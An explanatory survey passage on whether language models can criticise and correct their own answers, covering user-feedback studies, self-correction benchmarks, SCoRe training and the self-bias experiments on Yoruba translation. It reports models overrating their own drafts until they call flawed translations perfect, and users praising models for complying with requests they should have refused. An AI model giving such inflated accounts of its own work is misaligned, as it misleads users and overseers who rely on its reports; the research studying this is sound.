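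Before criticising an answer, a user has to decide whether to believe it. In the Rel-A.I. experiment, 50 people saw only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) repeated the experiment with language models in place of people. People relied on confidently worded answers about college maths 90.1% of the time. Mistral Small, the model that matched people most closely, did so 43.2% of the time. Across all 15 combinations of subject and wording, its reliance rates differed from people's by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

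A model with the wrong overall level could still be useful if it got the differences between subjects right. Mistral Small's average error on those differences was 8.3 points, so its simulated users were less accurate than assuming no difference between subjects, which Wang and Hu calculate would give an error of 4.6. They calculate that a new group of 50 people would differ from the first by about 3.5 points. The larger models did get the broad order right, relying more on confident answers than on hesitant ones. Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the best current models might do better. They also had to reconstruct which wording went with which question, because the original experiment did not release its individual responses.

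### The noise in real feedback

This counts against the critic only if real feedback is worth imitating, which Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) give reasons to doubt in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, but praise was rare. Some of the praise would be a harmful guide, because users congratulated models for complying with requests the models should have refused.

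Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had objected to. It wrote one version using the objection and the old answer, and another afresh from the original request. A reward model, which scores answers to predict what people would prefer, scored the version based on the objection higher in only 19% of pairs. When the reward model was also given the objection, the figure rose to 48%, still no better than chance.

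Training on the rewrites gave mixed results. On a set of short questions, Vicuna-7B, a small open model, scored 6.86 after training on rewrites that used WildChat users' objections and 6.38 after training on fresh rewrites of the same answers. On a harder set of longer questions, it scored 23.4 after training on the rewrites that used objections and 28.0 after training on the fresh ones. The untrained model scored 26.0 on the harder set, so training on the rewrites that used objections lowered its score there.

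Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the scoring for results like these, since their own judge often preferred answers that had not fixed the problem. That could well explain the 19%, where the reward model had no information about the user's complaint, but it explains the 48% less well. However, GPT-4o-mini was stronger than most of the models that had written the original answers, so its fresh attempts may have fixed many of the problems without help.

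The training results have another likely cause. Benchmarks consist of other people's questions, and one cook's wish for a vegan dish doesn't help with someone else's recipe. Feedback that is noise for training a general model can still be exactly the information required to revise that cook's recipe. The findings of Liu and colleagues are therefore a weak argument against using feedback to revise a response for the user who gave it.

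Later work also got more out of similar data. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) compares the probability a model gives each word of an answer with and without the user's next message in its context. If the user replies "I said YES or NO only", the extra words become less probable, and training discourages them. After training on 14,000 real conversations, Qwen3-8B improved slightly on all five measures reported, by 0.8 to 2.6 points, despite the noise in the data. A smaller version of the model lost 1.2 points on maths and coding.

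Users also can't report failures they can't see. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained very small models each night on the day's attempts to which a simulated customer had reacted favourably. In one test, the customer saw only the conversation and could not check whether the agent had changed the booking or order, and 80% of the attempts selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Real customers would have had no more information, but a critic with access to the records could have caught the failures.

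### How much of the first premise survives

The first premise is easiest to defend when the request itself determines what counts as success, as in MINT's problems, where raters found GPT-4's comments at least as helpful as people's. A critic can find a wrong root of an equation without knowing anything about the user. When the user can't check the result, the critic's feedback may even be more useful than the user's. The claim then has to be that the feedback matches what a well-informed user would say, since many actual users would say less, or thank the model for a wrong answer.

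In open-ended work, the share of feedback that a critic could supply depends on how one counts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filter classed 47.9% of objections as relevant to everyone, while Kikuta's scores imply that about three quarters of requests for changes add no new information. The figures probably differ mainly because of requests such as "make it shorter", which contain no new facts but express a personal preference. A critic can easily suggest a shorter text, but it can't tell whether this particular reader wants one.

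The critic could get some of the missing facts from the user's earlier corrections, from a list of stated preferences, or by asking a question before it criticises the draft. The user still has to provide the information, but only once rather than after every draft. Once the critic knows that the cook is vegan, parmesan in the recipe is an error that any competent reader could find.

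## Finding an error and fixing it

The second premise is that a model can fix an error once someone has pointed to it. To correct a draft, a model must notice that something is wrong, locate the mistake, and repair it. In the order for 24 pens, a model might notice that a discounted order can't cost more than the undiscounted one but not see which line is wrong. Or it might see that line 3 is wrong but not know how to take off a discount. A critique that locates the error covers the first two steps, so it helps most when the reviser can repair its own mistakes but can't find them.

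### Models checking their own answers

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could improve their answers without being told which were wrong. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered school maths problems, multiple-choice common-sense questions, and questions that require combining several facts from memory. Each model then wrote a review of any problems in its answer and answered again with that review in its prompt, for up to two rounds.

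Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had used the known answers to decide when to stop, so only wrong answers went to another round. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without using the known answers in this way. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model and questions | First answer | Reviewing only wrong answers | Reviewing every answer, two rounds |
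|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, combined facts | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, combined facts | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

All six scores rose when the known answers were used to stop the models from changing correct drafts, and all six fell when the models had to decide for themselves which drafts to change. GPT-4 answered only 100 or 200 questions of each kind, so its smaller losses could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 answered 1,221 common-sense questions and lost almost half its score. The wrong options in that test tend to look relevant to the question, and asking GPT-3.5 to find problems seems to have pushed it towards one of them. In maths it kept its first answer 74.7% of the time, but when it changed an answer,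 it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

Rewording the review request did not stop scores from falling. With three different instructions, GPT-4-Turbo scored 90 or 91% in maths after two rounds of review, compared with 91.5% for its first answers. Llama 2 fell from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5%.

Two other explanations account for some of the earlier gains. One is that a model that reviews its work gets more attempts. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated school maths problems for two rounds, with nine responses in all, they scored 83.0%, but a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%. The other is that the first instruction was poor. Self-Refine had reported a rise from 44.0 to 67.0 on a task that required writing text with a given set of words. Huang and colleagues found that the feedback instructions described the task better than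 the first-draft instructions did. When they wrote a clearer first instruction, the first drafts scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1.

These models are long outdated, and their results don't show what current models can do. The experiment also tests noticing, locating and repairing an error together, so we can't tell which step failed.

### Locating the first wrong step

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding an error and fixing it separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, then one of Google's largest models, to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects that people swap. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in four kinds of puzzle, and a program did most of the marking in the fifth. The annotators had no special expertise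 and almost always agreed, so the errors were not subtle. In one solution, PaLM 2 dropped "hypochlorite" from a list of four words at the fourth step, although the word was back in its place in the final answer.

Several models then had to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, scoring 52.9% when it gave a yes-or-no verdict on one step at a time. PaLM 2 scored 23.7% on its own solutions with the same method.

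To test error correction, Tyen and colleagues cut off each of PaLM 2's solutions just before the marked step, had PaLM 2 write a different step, and let it continue from there. As a control, they restarted the solutions from a randomly chosen step. The last two columns of the table show the share of wrong answers that became right.

| Puzzle | PaLM 2 locates the error | GPT-4 locates the error | Repaired from the true location | Repaired from a random location |
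|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 16.3% | 44.3% | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Swapped objects | 28.0% | 65.3% | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 38.0% | 67.7% | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic | 21.7% | 42.7% | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Matching brackets | 14.4% | 44.3% | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Knowing the location clearly helped, since PaLM 2 repaired 1.7 to 3.5 times as many answers from the true location as from a random one. But more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong in every puzzle, so "can correct them" in the paper's title overstates the result. The procedure was also a crude test of repair, because PaLM 2 never read a criticism or saw the step it had got wrong, and it could easily make another mistake later. A written critique might well have produced more repairs.

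Noticing that a solution was wrong somewhere was hard too. Because 85% of the solutions in the test had wrong answers, calling every solution wrong would score 78 out of 100 on Tyen and colleagues' measure. GPT-4 scored between 76 and 86, depending on the puzzle, when it judged one step at a time. PaLM 2 scored below 57 on all five puzzles.

Asking models to check more carefully did not reliably help. When GPT-4 reasoned at length before each verdict, it located 90.7% of errors in the puzzle about swapped objects but only 10.3% in logical deduction. Across the models, more elaborate checks caught more errors but also raised more false alarms, probably because each extra verdict is another chance to reject a correct step.

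Restarting from a correctly located error can still lose a right answer, because some right answers follow a wrong step, as in the word-sorting example. Tyen and colleagues calculate that for swapped objects their method would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%. The second figure is a rough estimate, since it rests on three of 45 right answers becoming wrong, but it fits Reitich's formula, in which such losses matter more as drafts improve.

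A model that has the right answer may still fail to find the mistake. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gave models a student's faulty solution and the reference solution, and the models struggled to locate the first wrong step. A student may take a different approach from the reference solution, so comparing the two line by line isn't always enough.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors. GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times the share that DeepSeek's stronger model did. The paper hypothesizes that stronger models make "deeper" errors. In other words, a strong model gets the easy questions right, so only hard ones are left among its errors. The comparison therefore doesn't show that weaker models are better at correction, since the models were correcting different mistakes.

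### Legal questions, essays and checklists

Unlike puzzles, much of what people ask of chatbots has no single right answer. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,000 problems from 11 domains, including essay questions from the California bar exam, humanities questions from Korean universities, and university mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, which GPT-4.1 uses to mark the answer. An answer passes only if it satisfies every item.

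The 34 models in the study had up to five turns. In self-refinement, the model received only a general request to improve its answer and could stop when it judged its answer good enough. In guided refinement, it received the checklist items that its last answer had failed to meet. The table gives the percentage of problems passed.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, self-refinement | Fifth turn, guided |
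|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

The first four were among the strongest models of 2025, though newer ones have since overtaken them. On their own they improved by about 2 points at most, but when shown the unmet items, three of the four passed more than 90% of the problems. The small Llama model still failed most problems after four rounds of guidance, so pointing out what is missing isn't enough for every model.

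An answer that goes from satisfying six of ten items to satisfying nine still falls below the pass mark, so models may have improved their answers more in self-refinement than the table suggests. The averages also hide differences between fields. On legal questions, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points without guidance and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

Lee and colleagues then gave two models the complete checklist without saying which items were unmet. By the fifth turn, Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate had risen to 75.8%, and Llama-3.1-70B's had risen from 4.7% to 48.2%. When models received only half of the items, they addressed those and made little progress on the rest. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can refine their answers but can't tell what needs fixing.

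That description fits the results, but failing to spot a mistake is only one possible cause. The checklist also tells the model what the examiners wanted, and an essay can omit a point they expected without containing anything a careful reader would call an error. Experts judged 96.1% of a sample of items appropriate for marking the answers, but a reader might not have been able to work those items out from the question. When an item can't be worked out that way, the guidance adds a requirement that was not in the request, as the user in the previous section did by wanting a vegan recipe.

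DeepSeek-R1's results suggest another cause. It is a reasoning model, so it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. In the first turn, it often checked and reconsidered its reasoning in this working. After that turn, its working became 69.7% shorter. In an example from Lee and colleagues, by the third turn it was mostly confirming that its previous answer was consistent. A model that has already checked its draft may find little more by checking it the same way again. It may also simply treat what it wrote as correct, which the next section discusses.

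### Where self-correction helps

Kamoi and colleagues looked for the conditions under which self-correction had worked in studies published up to May 2024. They found three:

- The answer is much easier to check than to produce. A request to name politicians born in New York is an example, because the model can check each name separately.
- Reliable feedback comes from outside, for instance from a program that runs the code.
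- Developers have trained the model to criticise or revise, usually with more than 100,000 examples.

Outside these conditions, they found no major study that showed a model successfully correcting itself using feedback it was prompted to give itself. They count a correction as a success only if the first draft was the best the model could produce with the same information, so a system that searches the web only when revising gets no credit for beating a draft written from memory. They also recommend measuring the accuracy of the feedback directly, because a better final answer doesn't show that the criticism was right.

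Later results support the first condition and extend it to newer models. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* had five models look for values that satisfy a logical formula (SAT). Finding such values is hard, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula. When the models reviewed their own answers, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek V3.1, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. None of the five models changed more than 2.1% of the answers from correct to incorrect.

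The gains were much smaller on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, where a model can't check its answers as mechanically. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of the answers and spoiled 9.3%. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, gains tended to be larger when two judge models rated the answers as easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65). On tasks that were hard to verify and required little reasoning, such as recommending a film, a second look helped little or did harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did worse at Codenames, a word-association game, apparently because it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns.

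Some of these gains may come from the extra work of a second attempt, not from finding an error. The study compares revised answers with first answers, but not with a fresh attempt or a vote among several attempts. For the logical formulas and word games, the model was asked only to take another look, not to write a critique.

Bilal and colleagues, whose method puts eight attempts through four rounds of revision, tested the critique step's contribution by removing it. On a standard set of maths problems, a very small Qwen model scored 29.4% when it voted among eight unrevised answers, 55.6% when it revised them without writing a critique, and 58.0% with the critique. The critique therefore accounted for only 2.4 points of the 28.6-point improvement. For a larger Qwen model trained for maths, it accounted for 1.2 of the 2.6 points gained. Revising with a critique uses much more computation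 than voting among eight answers, so these figures don't show that it is the best use of that computation.

The most recent evidence comes from *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which tested thirteen models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, including GPT-6 Astra. In each problem, the model chose the best of four designs for a computer system that runs language models. A simulator with a deliberately planted flaw in its code recommended one of the designs. In half of the problems the recommended design was still the best despite the flaw, and in the other half a different design was better. After choosing, the model was asked to review its choice and name any flaw that mattered, without any hint about whether the choice was right. Each model attempted each of the 58 problems three times.

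| Model | Right at first, of 174 | Right after review | Corrected | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 166 | 14 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 137 | 150 | 14 | 1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 102 | 116 | 23 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 110 | 31 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89 | 91 | 17 | 15 |

Twelve of the thirteen models did better after the review, and the two strongest almost never changed a correct choice to a wrong one. This result is very different from the one in 2023. However, the review request directed the models' attention to flaws in the simulator, and they could open files they had skipped the first time. GPT-5.6 Sol read the faulty code before its first choice in only 4% of conversations but had read it by the end in 80%. Hwang and colleagues did not test an independent second attempt, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from self-correction and how much from more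 reading and thought.

The same study provides the clearest evidence that noticing a flaw isn't enough. About a quarter of the responses that correctly identified the planted flaw still chose the wrong design. When Hwang and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol at the start to check the simulator's code against its specification, the model identified the flaw in 166 responses instead of 112. But its right choices rose only from 110 to 119, because it now also rejected many sound recommendations after finding a real fault and misjudging its consequences. A critic that reports real but unimportant faults could mislead a reviser in the same way.

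The 2023 conclusion that models can't correct their own reasoning is therefore no longer true in general. It still holds fairly well when checking an answer is as hard as producing it, or when the request doesn't state what makes an answer good. A critic can help most in those cases, provided it has information that the generator lacks.

### Training a model to correct itself

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that training could change the result. Before training, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition maths problems fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, because the model corrected 4.6% of its answers but changed 15.8% from right to wrong.

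Training the model on examples of good corrections failed. After training on its own successful corrections, it changed even more right answers to wrong ones, 19.6%. A second version, trained on pairs of wrong and right answers and on some right answers left unchanged to teach restraint, stopped changing its answers altogether. Models trained on a fixed set of old mistakes also got better at correcting those mistakes, but not the new ones they made themselves.

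The method that worked, called SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and training favours the ones that earn a reward. The model practises on its own current mistakes. In the first stage, training improves the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the model would have written before this training. This prevents the model from learning to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. In the second stage, training rewards both attempts and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first. A program checks the answers against known correct ones during training, but not when the finished model is used.

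After this training, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. In one problem, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first answered 1. After a general instruction that there might be an error, it replaced the 8 with its remainder and correctly got 3.

Most of the improvement came from spoiling fewer right answers. The share of answers that the model spoiled fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share it repaired rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. In programming, where Kumar and colleagues trained the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, most of the improvement came from repairs, which rose from 7.9% to 15.2% of all problems, while spoiled answers fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

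The programming experiment also shows that a model can get better at repairing errors without getting better at noticing them. Training on pairs of wrong and right programs raised a model's success rate at fixing programs known to be faulty from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the model had to decide for itself whether its own program needed fixing, its accuracy fell from 56.1% on the first attempt to 54.3% on the second. A critic that reliably identified the faulty programs would have let the model use its improved repair skill.

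These Gemini models are old, but later reasoning models rely on similar training. Kamoi and colleagues note that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to recognise and correct mistakes while reasoning. Such a model does much of its self-correction before it produces a first draft, which may be why a separate review afterwards often adds little.

Not all of that checking is useful. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) counted the phrases in a model's reasoning that signal second thoughts. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek answered 55.6% of a set of competition problems correctly, but only 26% of these phrases appeared in its correct answers. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of superficial reflection. But a model probably uses more of these phrases on hard problems, so the low figure doesn't prove that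 the reflection was useless.

They also trained the model on its own critiques, keeping only those that agreed with the known answers. Its average score on four tests rose from 58.5% to 61.7%, compared with 59.1% after training on the same amount of its own correct solutions. A further stage, in which a strong model such as GPT-4o scored the quality of the reflection, raised the average to 65.1%. Training on critiques therefore improved the model's answers more than training on solutions did, but it required known answers to filter the critiques.

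### When the hint gives away the answer

A critique can raise a model's score without the model understanding its mistake, because the critique itself may narrow down the answer. For a yes-or-no question, "that's wrong" gives the answer away completely. The common-sense questions that Huang and colleagues used have five options. If someone tells a model that its choice is wrong and it then guesses among the other four, it will be right a quarter of the time. With a second guess, the chance of finding the right option rises to a half. In general, if a share p of first answers is right and the model gets r further guesses among k options, then

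expected score from guessing = p + (1 − p) × r / (k − 1)

GPT-3.5 started at 75.8%, so two rounds of blind guessing would have taken it to 87.9%. It scored 89.7% when known answers determined when to stop, so nearly all of its gain could have come from ruling out wrong answers. GPT-4 scored 85.5%, less than the 91% that guessing would have produced, presumably because it often stuck to its first answer.

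Short answers have the same problem in a milder form. In the order for pens, line 3 adds 14.40 to 72. A reviser told only that line 3 is wrong can try subtraction, the obvious alternative, without understanding discounts. In code, a critique that points to one comparison sign leaves few ways to change it. An informed critic may also put part of the reference answer into the critique. Guided refinement carries this risk too, because Lee and colleagues had models write most of the checklists from reference answers. If an item checks whether the essay reaches a particular conclusion, telling a model that it failed the item reveals what to conclude.

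An experiment can rule out much of this by adding two comparison groups. One group of drafts should receive only the verdict and the same number of further attempts, as with MINT's lazy user. The other should receive a hint in the same form that points to a random step, as in the control by Tyen and colleagues. Since a random choice sometimes hits the step with the error, this control may slightly understate the value of knowing the location.

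A researcher can test whether the critique contains the answer by showing it to a model that is given the question but not the draft. If that model does better than with the question alone, the critique reveals something about the answer. A model is less likely to fix its answer by luck when the task has many possible answers. After a repair, the researcher can change the numbers and ask again. A model that has understood the discount will correctly price 30 pens at 4 euros each, while one that only switched a sign may add the discount again.

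Sound drafts need hints as well, because otherwise the model can infer from receiving a hint that its draft is wrong. Hwang and colleagues did this by arranging their problems in pairs with the same designs, flaw and recommendation, where the model should keep the recommended design in one problem and reject it in the other. A model that always follows or always rejects the recommendation can solve at most one problem in each pair. GPT-6 Astra solved both in 79 of 87 attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 65, while the other eleven models each did so in fewer than half.

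## How a model overrates its own work

The third premise is that a model can't criticise its own work without bias. A biased critic errs mostly in one direction, whereas a critic that merely finds errors hard to spot may be too harsh on some drafts and too lenient on others. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested six models and found that they overrated their own drafts, and that the overrating grew as they refined them. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still cites the paper for both findings.

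### Two measures of self-bias

Self-bias is the amount by which a model's score for its own output exceeds the output's true quality. For n outputs, Xu and colleagues define it as

Bias = (1/n) × Σᵢ (model's score for output i − true quality of output i)

In the translation experiments, a human rater and the model each score the model's translation. Both scores start at 0 and lose 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, down to −25. If the human rater finds two major errors and one minor one, the translation scores −11. If the model detects only the minor error, it scores its translation −1, overrating it by 10 points.

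An average can hide a lopsided pattern. Suppose a model underrates four sentences by 1 point each and overrates a fifth by 4 points. Its bias is zero, although its errors are clearly not symmetrical. Xu and colleagues therefore add a second measure, distance skewness. If xᵢ is the model's score for output i minus its true quality, then

dSkew = 1 − Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ|xᵢ + xⱼ|

Both sums run over all pairs of outputs. The top sum measures how far the errors lie from one another, and the bottom sum measures how far they lie from one another's mirror images across zero. When overrating and underrating balance exactly, the two sums are equal and dSkew is 0. When the model overrates every output by the same amount, the top sum is zero and dSkew is 1. In the five-sentence example, dSkew is 0.375.

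Distance skewness (dSkew) does not measure how much a model overrates its own work. A model that overrates every sentence by 1 point and one that overrates every sentence by 20 points both have a dSkew of 1, so the bias figure is more informative.

### Ten rounds of translation

Xu and colleagues had the models translate 100 sentences each from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. They avoided languages such as Chinese because GPT-4 already translated those almost as well as people do, which left little to improve.

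In each round, the model listed the errors in its current translation, with their type and severity, and wrote a new version. It then listed the errors in the new version and kept it only if it scored the new version higher. The model saw only the latest version and critique. The same model generated, critiqued and revised the translation, and also decided whether each revision was an improvement.

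To check the results, a graduate student compared 50 of the Yoruba translations with a reference translation, before the first round and after the tenth.

| Model | Student's score, before and after | Model's own score, before and after | Bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0, −15.1 | −6.92, −0.52 | 8.06, 14.6 |
| Gemini | −17.3, −18.3 | −8.92, −0.72 | 9.62, 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2, −21.9 | −2.61, −0.03 | 19.6, 21.9 |

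After ten rounds, GPT-4 rated its translations almost faultless, while the student found no measurable improvement. GPT-4's distance skewness rose from 0.45 to 0.69, so its overrating also became more one-sided. GPT-3.5 wrote the worst translations and rated them nearly perfect from the start, so its bias had little room to grow. Gemini's starting figures are slightly inconsistent, since its two scores imply a bias of 8.4 rather than 9.62, but the increase is large either way.

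One rater and 50 sentences are too few to give exact figures. For everything else in the translation experiments, Xu and colleagues estimated true quality with BLEURT, a program that scores a translation by its similarity to a reference. They converted its scores to the human scale using 28,125 translations that people had rated in a translation competition. This conversion may not suit Yoruba, so the size of the bias is uncertain. The conversion is less likely to explain why the bias grew, because it was the same in every round and the student's marks were flat too.

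Two other tasks avoid the problem, because a program can check the answers exactly. In one, the models had to write a text containing about 30 given words, such as "toddler", "piano" and "plaster". GPT-4 used every word in about 40% of its first drafts and GPT-3.5 in about 2%. GPT-3.5 reached about 20% by the fifth round of refinement, after which neither model improved much. Both models' estimates of their own success rose faster than their actual success, so their bias increased even though their results improved.

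Bias also rose on the other task, a set of 100 competition maths problems. It rose even when the models used a vote among ten fresh solutions instead of a written critique, so the effect doesn't require a written critique.

### A sentence that GPT-4 came to call perfect

One Yoruba sentence quotes a researcher who has four-month-old mice that are no longer diabetic. GPT-4 first translated it as "At this point, we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", mistaking the animals' age for their number and reversing the medical result. The human score was −11, and GPT-4 gave its translation the same score, so its judgment was accurate at this stage.

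In the first revision, the rats became "four healthy rats that have developed diabetes", and "he added" became "he clarified". The human score fell to −12, but GPT-4's own score rose to −10, so GPT-4 kept the change. The second revision changed the wording to "four non-diabetic rats" and "he elaborated". GPT-4 found no errors and scored the sentence 0, but the human score was −11 again.

Neither revision changed the age or the order of events. GPT-4 changed the adjective and the verb of speaking, which were not the main problem, and then stopped criticizing the sentence. It had earlier identified the sentence as bad, so a poor grasp of Yoruba can't fully explain why it later called the sentence perfect.

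### Better English, but not a better translation

The changes in that example suggest that the models were polishing their prose. Xu and colleagues found some support for this with another automatic measure, on which fluency and understandability rose over the rounds but translation quality did not.

Another experiment tested whether a model favours text in its own style. A separate translation system, Madlad400-10b, translated 100 Yoruba sentences. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini then rewrote these translations in their own words, without being asked to improve them. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations. Bias rose for all three models after the rewriting, mainly because the rewritten versions were worse but the models scored them as improvements.

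When a language model rewrites a text, it usually makes the text smoother as well as more like its own writing. The models may therefore have rewarded smooth English, regardless of who wrote it. Testing this would require each model to also score paraphrases by the other two. The experiment still shows that a model can overrate a text whose content came from another system.

Models newer than those of 2024 still prefer polish. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had professional translators rate literary translations before and after four newer models revised their own work. The test covered seven language pairs and more than a million translated words. The table shows how the translators' ratings, out of 100, changed when the models were simply asked to improve the translation.

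| Model | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |

All four models improved their translations overall, so the finding that self-refinement brings no gain in quality doesn't hold for newer models and more widely used languages. But only GPT-OSS-120B, which started far behind the others, became more accurate. A gain in style alone is valuable in a novel but matters much less in a scientific sentence about diabetic mice.

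Writing a critique that listed the errors before revising did not help the models. GPT-5.2 gained 5.5 points overall, about the same as without the list, and DeepSeek-V3 gained only 1.7. Tan and colleagues found little overlap between the listed errors and those an automatic judge identified, and concluded that the models' diagnoses of their own work were unreliable.

Tan and colleagues also measured the probability that DeepSeek-V3 assigned to its translations. Revision made the text more probable as a piece of writing in the target language but less probable as a translation of the source. This fits the idea that a model revises towards the kind of text it would write anyway. They did not ask the models to score themselves, so the experiment can't show whether self-bias also rose.

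### A critic that had seen the reference

Xu and colleagues then replaced the models' self-feedback with feedback from InstructScore, a model trained to evaluate translations. InstructScore gave the location, type and severity of each error but no correction. Over five rounds, BLEURT scores rose steadily for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, and bias was much lower than with self-feedback.

Starting from the same first translation of the sentence about the mice, which scored −11, GPT-4 produced "four mice without diabetes that were diabetic", which scored −2. Its next version had "4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic that were diabetic" and scored −1. So GPT-4 could translate the sentence once it was given the locations of the errors.

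However, InstructScore had access to the reference translation. BLEURT also measures similarity to the reference, so the critic and the measure of success shared a standard. GPT-4's final version matches the reference almost word for word, although GPT-4 was not given the reference and other wordings would have been just as good. The better score presumably also came partly from a more reliable test of which revisions to keep, since InstructScore supplied the scores as well as the criticism.

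The experiment is good evidence that accurate feedback on where the errors are can correct a loop that has gone wrong under self-feedback. It is weak evidence that using an outside critic helps in itself, because the experiment changed both who gave the feedback and what the critic knew.

Xu and colleagues also found that model size helped. When three versions of Meta's Llama 2 refined their own Yoruba translations, the largest model's bias levelled off after the fifth round, while the two smaller models' bias kept growing.

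### Overrating without favouritism

A model that keeps whichever draft it scores highest will overrate the result even if it has no preference for its own work. Every score contains some error, and the draft with the highest score is likely to be one that was scored too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where the project with the best forecast tends to fall short of it.

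Suppose a model scores ten of its own drafts, all with a true quality of −15. Its scores are right on average, but the error on each has a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or 3 × 1.54 = 4.6 points, above the true quality. The model will therefore score the winning draft at about −10.4, though that draft is no better than the other nine.

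The drafts don't have to be equally good for this to happen. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let W be the draft with the highest score and B the draft that is truly the best. Then

score(W) − quality(W) ≥ score(W) − quality(B) ≥ score(B) − quality(B)

The first inequality holds because no draft is better than B, and the second because no draft scored higher than W. If the scorer is unbiased, the last expression averages zero, so the overrating of W averages zero or more.

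The inflation shrinks when the drafts differ widely in quality, because the highest-scoring draft is then usually the best one. It also shrinks when the scorer makes the same error on every draft, since a shared error doesn't affect which draft scores highest. If half the variance in the example's errors were common to all ten drafts, the inflation would fall from 4.6 points to about 3.3. Successive revisions of one sentence are very similar, so they probably share some of the scorer's error, which would reduce the inflation in refinement too.

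In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, three open models each wrote between 1 and 32 translations of a Yoruba sentence, scored them all, and picked the highest-scoring one. This imitates a training method called self-rewarding, in which a model learns from the answers it rates best. The last column of the table shows how much picking the highest score would alone inflate that score if all the translations were equally good, as a multiple of the scoring noise.

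| Candidates | Bias, DeepSeekMoE | Bias, Mixtral | Bias, LLaMA2-7B | Inflation from selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 | 1.03 × noise |
| 8 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 | 1.42 × noise |
| 16 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.7 | 1.77 × noise |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 | 2.07 × noise |

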